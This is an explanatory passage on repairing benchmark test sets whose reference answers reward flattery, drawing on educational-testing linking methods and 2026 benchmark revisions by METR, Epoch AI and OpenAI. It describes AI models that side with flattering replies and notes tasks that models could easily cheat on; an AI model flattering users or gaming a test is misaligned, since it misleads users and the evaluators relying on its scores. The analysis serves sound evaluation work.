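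The test also needs both models' results on every item, so nobody can use it with an old total score. That becomes a problem when a developer has withdrawn the old model. The developer may still have a copy, but outsiders can no longer run it, and if they kept no outputs or item-by-item results, they have only the published total. (Models that anyone can download avoid this problem, as long as somebody keeps the files.)

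### Only the total score

As before, $a$ is the clean score and $v$ the share of bad items on which the model sided with flattery. Solving $S = (1-\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon v$ for the clean score gives

$$a = \frac{S - \varepsilon v}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

The team doesn't know $v$, but it must lie between 0 and 1. Putting in those two values gives the limits

$$\frac{S-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} \;\le\; a \;\le\; \frac{S}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

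For A, with $S = 0.832$, the clean score lies between 0.752/0.92 = 81.7% and 0.832/0.92 = 90.4%. For B, whose total is 85.76% before rounding, it lies between 84.5% and 93.2%. The ranges overlap by nearly six points, so we can't tell from the totals alone which model is better. These are strict limits, not confidence intervals, so more test items wouldn't narrow them unless the contamination rate also fell.

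Two models' ranges overlap unless their original scores differ by more than ε, which is eight points here. Models released a year or more apart may well differ by that much, in which case an old leaderboard can still support a claim that one is better on the clean items, but it can't do so for models with closer scores. If the team swapped the labels instead of deleting the items, each model's range is 16 points wide, almost twice as wide as with deletion.

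Other evidence about how often each model favors flattery narrows the range of possible scores a lot. Suppose a separate test suggests that A picks the flattering reply on at most 20% of the bad items, and B on between 50% and 70%. A's clean score is then between 88.7% and 90.4%, and B's is between 87.1% and 88.9%. These ranges overlap only between 88.7% and 88.9%, which is nearly enough to show that A is ahead. But a model may flatter more or less when it writes its own replies than when it chooses between two, so the separate test should resemble this one as closely as possible.

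### Linking

Educational testers have worked on a harder version of this problem for decades. They couldn't retest the nine-year-olds of 1984 as nine-year-olds in 1986, because the children had turned eleven. They use linking, which converts scores from one version of a test to the scale of another. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* describes two ways to collect the data. Testers can randomly assign students to the old or new version, or they can include a set of old items in the new test. Those items should cover the content of the whole test.

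PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, used common items to put its 2003 reading results on the scale from 2000 (Monseur and Berezner, 2007, *The Computation of Equating Errors in International Surveys in Education*). The 2003 test contained 28 of the 138 reading items from 2000. Statisticians estimated how difficult each item was for the 2003 students, then used those difficulties to recalculate the 2000 students' results on the 28 items.

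In the worked example, the recalculated results have a mean of 505 and a standard deviation of 110, although the same students originally had 500 and 100. The simplest repair, a mean conversion, subtracts 5 from every score on the new scale. A linear conversion also corrects the spread:

$$\text{converted score} = 500 + \frac{100}{110}\,(\text{new score} - 505).$$

A 2003 student with 560 points gets 550 from the linear conversion and 555 from the mean conversion.

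A different set of common items would have given a slightly different conversion, and this uncertainty is the link error. Between 2000 and 2003, some of the 28 items became easier compared with the others, and some became harder. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of these changes and $n$ the number of common items,

$$\sigma_{\text{link}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0475}{28}} \approx 0.041,$$

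which is about 3.75 points on the PISA scale. Testing more students doesn't reduce it, although using more common items does. Monseur and Berezner think that the PISA figure is too low. Several questions often refer to the same text, so their difficulties tend to change together, and allowing for this raises the link error by about half.

Ignoring link error can make a chance difference look like a real change. Monseur and Berezner cite an analysis of American data by Sheehan and Mislevy, in which a fall in nine-year-olds' reading was three standard errors without link error and one with it. They also point to Cyprus, where an international mathematics survey that leaves out link error reported a significant rise of 9 points in 1999 and a significant fall of 17 in 2003. Those shifts could reflect real changes in the students, but they could also come from the choice of common items.

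In PISA, link error also includes uncertainty from changes in method. Since 2015, students have taken the test mainly on computers, and questions left blank at the end no longer count as wrong. The OECD, which runs PISA, did not recalculate the older results with the new methods, but it includes the resulting uncertainty when it tests whether a trend is significant. A benchmark team that has kept its old outputs can usually make a better comparison by rescoring them.

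### The 1986 reading anomaly

Linking can fail even if the common items keep the same wording. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) measures what American students know. In 1986, its reading results for 9- and 17-year-olds were far below those of 1984, although 13-year-olds had improved slightly. Rothman (1988), in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, reported that NAEP had apparently never had such a result in its 18 years and that it had delayed publication by at least four months.

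Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They suspected that one or more of NAEP's changes to the assessment had caused the anomaly, but couldn't estimate the effect from their data. A panel of experts also blamed the changes, according to Education Week's *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (1988). Most of the panel thought the changes may have particularly hurt "poorer students" and so lowered the average. One member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, disagreed and argued that the decline was real.

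NAEP tested students again in 1988 to find out. Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, reports that average reading ability had fallen only slightly between 1984 and 1986 at all three ages, and was back to its 1984 level by 1988. In the full analysis, *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) concluded that the large drops in the 1986 scores probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. Zwick (1992) adds that question order was part of the cause. The researchers still considered the results "not fully understood", and NAEP again left the 1986 scores out of its report on trends.

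They advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also recommended that NAEP use new items for long-term trends only after the items had appeared in two consecutive assessments. NAEP later split into two assessments, one that could adapt to new teaching and one that kept the old booklets and procedures so that researchers could follow trends.

Language models are less sensitive to this problem. An evaluator usually gives a model each item in a separate conversation, so deleting 80 items doesn't change what the model sees before the other 920. Recounting the clean subset is therefore safer for a model than for a student who answered all 1,000 questions in one sitting. The exception is a test in which several items share a conversation, as in the FaithDial data. Changes to the instructions, tools or grader can still affect every item, so a team correcting references should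 avoid making them at the same time.

### When items favour some test-takers

Linking assumes that a common item is equally hard for everyone of the same ability, in every year. Kolen gives the example of a science question about acid rain that became easier over time, presumably because the subject was in the news and not because students knew more science. A test item that leaks into training data becomes easier for models in much the same way.

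Items can also behave differently in different groups. OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) describes how PISA checks for this. For each item and each group of students (a country and language), statisticians compare the observed share of right answers at ability θ with the share that the item's usual difficulty predicts:

$$\text{RMSD}_g = \sqrt{\int \big[p_g^{\text{obs}}(\theta) - p_g^{\text{exp}}(\theta)\big]^2 f_g(\theta)\, d\theta}\,,$$

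where $f_g(\theta)$ describes how ability is distributed in group $g$. The result is an average distance between the two curves. If the distance is too large, the item gets its own difficulty in that group. In one case, a question was much harder in one country than in the others, even for students of the same ability.

Rule-breaking references violate this assumption badly. A and B are two points apart on the clean items, but A earns the point on 5% of the bad items and B on 60%, so the 80 bad items can't be given the same difficulty for both models. The team could give these items a separate difficulty for models that flatter, as PISA does for countries, but then the items would no longer help to compare A with B. The calculation also requires item-by-item results, and a team that has those can recount the scores on the clean items alone.

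A team without them might hope to link the two versions through other models. Suppose it has swapped the labels on the 80 items and can still run four older models on both versions. Their scores rise by 2, 4, 6 and 8 points, which means that they had sided with flattery on 30, 20, 10 and none of the 80 items. The mean rise is 5 points, with a standard deviation of 2.58. If the shifts roughly follow a bell curve, a 95% interval for one further model is

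$$5 \pm 3.18 \times 2.58 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{4}} \;\approx\; 5 \pm 9 \text{ points},$$

where 3.18 is the multiplier for an estimate based on only four runs. The corrected score could therefore be anywhere from about 4 points below the old score to 14 points above it. But swapping 80 labels in 1,000 can't raise a score by more than 8 points, so the upper part of the interval is impossible. Without any bridge runs, the team already knew that the shift was between −8 and +8. Four bridge runs have narrowed that to between −4 and +8.

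More bridge runs would give a more precise estimate of the average shift, but individual models would still differ from it. Even with hundreds of runs and the same spread, the interval for one further model would be about ±5 points. An accurate average is often enough for PISA because the survey compares whole populations, but a developer usually wants to know about one particular model.

Adding any constant to every old score, including the average shift, would also leave B wrongly ahead of A. A PISA-style linear conversion wouldn't help either, because it stretches or compresses the differences between models but never reverses them.

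The interval also assumes that the missing model resembles the four that remain. If its developer withdrew it because it flattered too much, its shift could easily be smaller than any of theirs, or even negative. In that case, a team should rely on the limits from the total score and narrow them with any other evidence of how much the model flattered.

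## Should a team correct the test set, keep it frozen or report both?

A team needs a good reason to correct a test set, because any correction leaves some old scores that nobody can convert exactly. The alternatives are to keep the test unchanged, stop using it, or publish results on both versions for a while.

### Keeping the test frozen

A frozen test scores every model on the same items with the same answer key, and extending a trend takes only one run per new model. NAEP kept its old booklets for this reason.

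Freezing also stops a team from adjusting the test in its own favour. Corrections involve many small judgements, such as whether a reply that mentions one of two spelling mistakes counts as flattery. People who have seen the scores may make these judgements in their own favour without meaning to cheat. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how much one reasonable choice can change a result. METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, at about 12 hours, but it falls to 7 hours and 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks, which METR says it could reasonably have left out. A developer making such a choice would have its own model in the comparison, which METR does not.

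Two papers from 2026 leave their test labels unchanged, which can look like freezing a faulty test. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduce SelectiveRM, a way to train reward models on data with wrong labels. They deliberately flipped some labels, but only in the training data. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a second method.

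However, these test labels record whether a single reply scored above or below the dataset's average on helpfulness, overall quality or severity of harm, not whether it was the preferred reply. A dangerous reply labelled as severely harmful is therefore a sound test item. Kumar and colleagues' finding that 82.2% of the preferred replies in PKU-SafeRLHF are unsafe doesn't apply here, although both papers use that dataset.

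Pan and colleagues defend their choice of datasets with estimates from Cleanlab, a program that looks for probable labelling errors. It flagged 1.4% to 6.1% of the labels in the three datasets they used, compared with 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in another dataset, SHP. Like reward-model voting, Cleanlab could miss a consistent preference for flattery, because it relies on a model's predictions. But neither paper sets out behaviour rules that the labels could break, and there is no good reason to call these test sets contaminated.

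If anything, the CleanRM experiments are an argument against freezing a test with known faults. The researchers corrupted the training data and the validation data (used to choose settings) in the same way, and kept only the test labels clean. On one dataset, an ordinary reward model had an $R^2$ of −0.187, worse than giving every reply the average rating. CleanRM scored 0.343, where 1 would be perfect. If the test labels had contained the same corruptions, the ordinary model would probably have looked much better, because it had learned to predict them.

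A frozen test set also keeps rewarding the fault. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and often keep the one with the best score. They should choose it using a separate validation set, but if the same annotators labelled both sets, both probably reward flattery. Here are four invented checkpoints from one run, scored on a set with the same 8% contamination rate as the flattery test.

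| Checkpoint | Accuracy on the clean items | Sides with flattery on the bad items | Score with the original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0% | 10% | 79.9% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 20% | 82.6% |
| 3 | 88.5% | 40% | 84.6% |
| 4 | 88.0% | 60% | 85.8% |

The team would keep checkpoint 4, even though checkpoint 2 is just as accurate on the clean items and favors flattery a third as often. If the next round of training starts from checkpoint 4 and the team selects the same way again, the model could become more flattering with each round. That risk outweighs the benefit of a stable trend line.

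### Correcting the test and scoring models again

Epoch AI released version 2 of FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark, on 12 June 2026, with 135 problems corrected and 12 others removed. A month earlier, it had put a warning on the benchmark's page and promised updated scores after a human review, so readers knew to distrust the old scores while they waited for the update.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the corrected version of FrontierMath and that their ranking stayed similar. Correcting ordinary errors would have this effect, since such errors lower the scores of all good models. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* quotes Epoch AI as saying it had added version 2 scores for a selection of notable earlier models. Epoch AI still links to version 1, which may have the only scores for models outside that selection.

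METR revised its time horizons twice in early 2026. In January, it expanded its task suite from 170 tasks to 228 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat.

METR published the old and new estimates side by side. Some of them, in minutes, are:

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
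|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (later version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Only 14 of the 33 models have new estimates. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools, and some had been too weak at release to affect the trend. Such gaps are the main drawback of correcting a test, and they grow as developers withdraw old models.

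METR switched to different evaluation software at the same time, which could have made the changes impossible to interpret. To measure the software's effect, it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes with the new software, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR also ran three models on the new tasks with both programs, and each model's horizon was very similar with either one. METR concluded that the software explained a relatively small share of the changes.

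Because estimated horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, progress since 2023 now looks faster, with horizons doubling every 131 days instead of every 165. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so some of the apparent acceleration comes from the change in tasks.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the faster estimates as the most relevant news in the update. It contrasts growth of about tenfold a year with about threefold before 2024. Most of that contrast comes from looking at a more recent period, not from the new tasks. Even on the old tasks, horizons had doubled every 109 days since 2024, which is also about tenfold a year. Readers can work this out only because METR kept the old estimates.

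In March, METR corrected the calculation and left the tasks alone. It models the probability that an AI system succeeds on a task of length $t$ as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}},$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR had meant to choose the $h$ and $\beta$ that made the observed results most likely. By mistake, the calculation also penalised large values of $\beta$, which made the curves too flat. A very capable model succeeds on most of the tasks METR has, so its curve reaches 50% only near the longest ones, and a flatter curve gets there later. The correction therefore lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

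This correction had almost none of the drawbacks of the January revision. METR could repeat the calculation on results it already had, so no model was left without a corrected score. If the flattery team kept its item-by-item results, it can do the same, and it then has very little reason to keep the test set frozen.

### Retiring the test

OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 after its audit found many faulty problems. In July, after another audit, it also withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

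Retiring a test makes sense if it has many faults and each repair takes hours of expert work. The case is stronger if the items are public, because new models may have trained on the answers, which would give them an unfair advantage even on a repaired version. Retiring a test also means no longer using it to choose checkpoints.

But the replacement test may have faults nobody has found yet, as the five months between OpenAI's two decisions suggest. Retiring a test also ends the trend in scores and lets developers drop a test they are doing badly on, so they should publish the audit behind the decision. Other teams may prefer to repair the test, as Dan and colleagues did with SWE-Bench Pro.

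People may also keep citing scores from a test without knowing that its developer has retired it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public catalogue of results on 635 benchmarks. The catalogue has an optional field for recording whether a benchmark is still maintained, out of use or replaced by a newer version, but nobody had filled it in for any of them. The field is new, so this may change.

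If the flattery team retired its test set, it would throw away 920 sound items to get rid of 80 bad ones. Retiring the set would be more reasonable if the audit had found 500 bad items.

### Keeping both versions

A team can correct its test set and still keep the old version. *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests programs that detect malicious "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that people install to give an AI agent new abilities. The benchmark contains 9,740 skills, of which 7,505 are malicious. The researchers froze the version used in their paper and set unusually clear rules for handling later changes.

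| Change | What the maintainers do | Effect on the frozen version |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer documentation | Record it in the change log | None |
| Corrected label or content | Issue a new release and recalculate whatever depends on it | Stays available, unchanged |
| New or removed source of data | Issue a new release that lists the differences | None |
| New division into training and test data | Give the new division its own version | Old results keep their original meaning |
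| New detector | Record its settings and the release it was tested on | None |

They also ask researchers to name the release and the evaluation procedure with every published result. Wang and colleagues would require a new release for even one corrected label. That seems safer than treating the correction as a bug fix, because a small edit can reverse the ranking of two models.

The researchers withdrew doubtful labels. In 34 cases, the same text was labelled malicious in one record and harmless in another. In one case, four records contained the same spreadsheet skill, two with each label. The original labels may all have been right, because they could depend on the situation in which an agent used the skill, and the benchmark includes only the text. The researchers excluded all 34 cases from the main benchmark and listed them separately so that others can examine the conflicts.

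A team can publish a list of withdrawn items without revealing their contents. Wang and colleagues publish identifiers and digital fingerprints, and a team with a private test could publish only identifiers.

Change logs vary in how much they help. Epoch AI gives the number of problems it corrected and removed at each difficulty level. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides both versions of the estimates, the raw data and the analysis code. In its log entry for 3 March, METR reported correcting a mistake that affected its measurements, but it didn't give the size of the effect until a longer post on 20 March. A good entry would include the effect on a few well-known models from the start.

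If a team reports both scores, a developer can advertise whichever is higher. The team should therefore name the corrected score as the main one before it sees the results. It can stop publishing the old score once every model in its comparisons has a corrected score, but it should keep the old files.

### Changes that nobody announces

*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) describes a case in which benchmark scores changed without a change log. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it published a table of scores, took the page down and put it back up with different numbers. Some of the scores changed again over the next day. Forlini reconstructed the changes for Fortune from copies in an internet archive.

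| Figure | First version | After republication | A day later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

In the first version, Astra hallucinated about a third as often as its predecessor, and in the second, about a fifth as often. The mathematics scores are all consistent with a test of 41 problems, the number left in Tier 4 after excluding the two that Epoch AI has made public. On a test of that size, Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, would have gone from 36 solved problems to 32, then to 34.

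None of this proves that OpenAI manipulated the figures. OpenAI told Forlini that scores vary by a few points with the exact model version, the surrounding software and the run. It also said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected the models people can use. Some changes also raised competitors' scores. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, rose from 56.6% to 58.1% on a medical test.

These were changes to scores, and there is no suggestion that OpenAI altered the tests. But in either case, readers see a number change and can't tell why. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that companies should report what has changed about an assessment when they revise a result. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers who also worked on *Evaluation Cards*, pointed out that OpenAI's documentation for the hallucination test doesn't even give the number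 of items.

Outsiders usually have no second measurement to compare with. In the catalogue that Reuel and colleagues examined, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. If the flattery team replaced 83.2% with 90.0% on its website without mentioning the correction, probably no one could work out what had happened.

### What the flattery team should do

To monitor a single training run, the team needs only the corrected labels, because nobody will compare the checkpoints with last year's model. Choosing by the old score would also select checkpoint 4. The team should audit its validation set the same way as the test set and then keep one version for the whole run. If the audit finishes halfway through the run, the team should rescore the earlier checkpoints too. Otherwise, deleting the bad items at checkpoint 3 would raise the curve by 3.9 points, which could easily be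 mistaken for a breakthrough in training.

It should also plot how often the model favors flattery on the bad items. In the example, that share doubles between the first two checkpoints, but the overall score shows no sign of a problem.

For a release decision, the team should again rely on the corrected test, and it should settle the list of bad items before it sees the new model's scores. A scores only two points higher than B on the corrected test, which could be chance. The difference is much clearer on the 80 bad items, where A sides with flattery on 4 and B on 48. A company with a rule against flattery shouldn't replace A with B on this evidence, whatever B's overall score on the old test.

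A team needs to report both versions only when it wants to claim progress over last year. Readers who compare A's published score with B's new one will see a gain that comes from the correction. The team should publish all four scores and compare the two corrected ones, which don't support a claim of progress. If A is no longer available and only its total score survives, B's corrected score falls within the range of A's possible corrected scores, so the team still can't claim progress.

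The change log could read: "Version 2 removes 80 of 1,000 items whose preferred reply flattered the user. Model A's score rises from 83.2% to 90.0% and model B's from 85.8% to 88.0%. Version 1 and the IDs of the removed items remain available."
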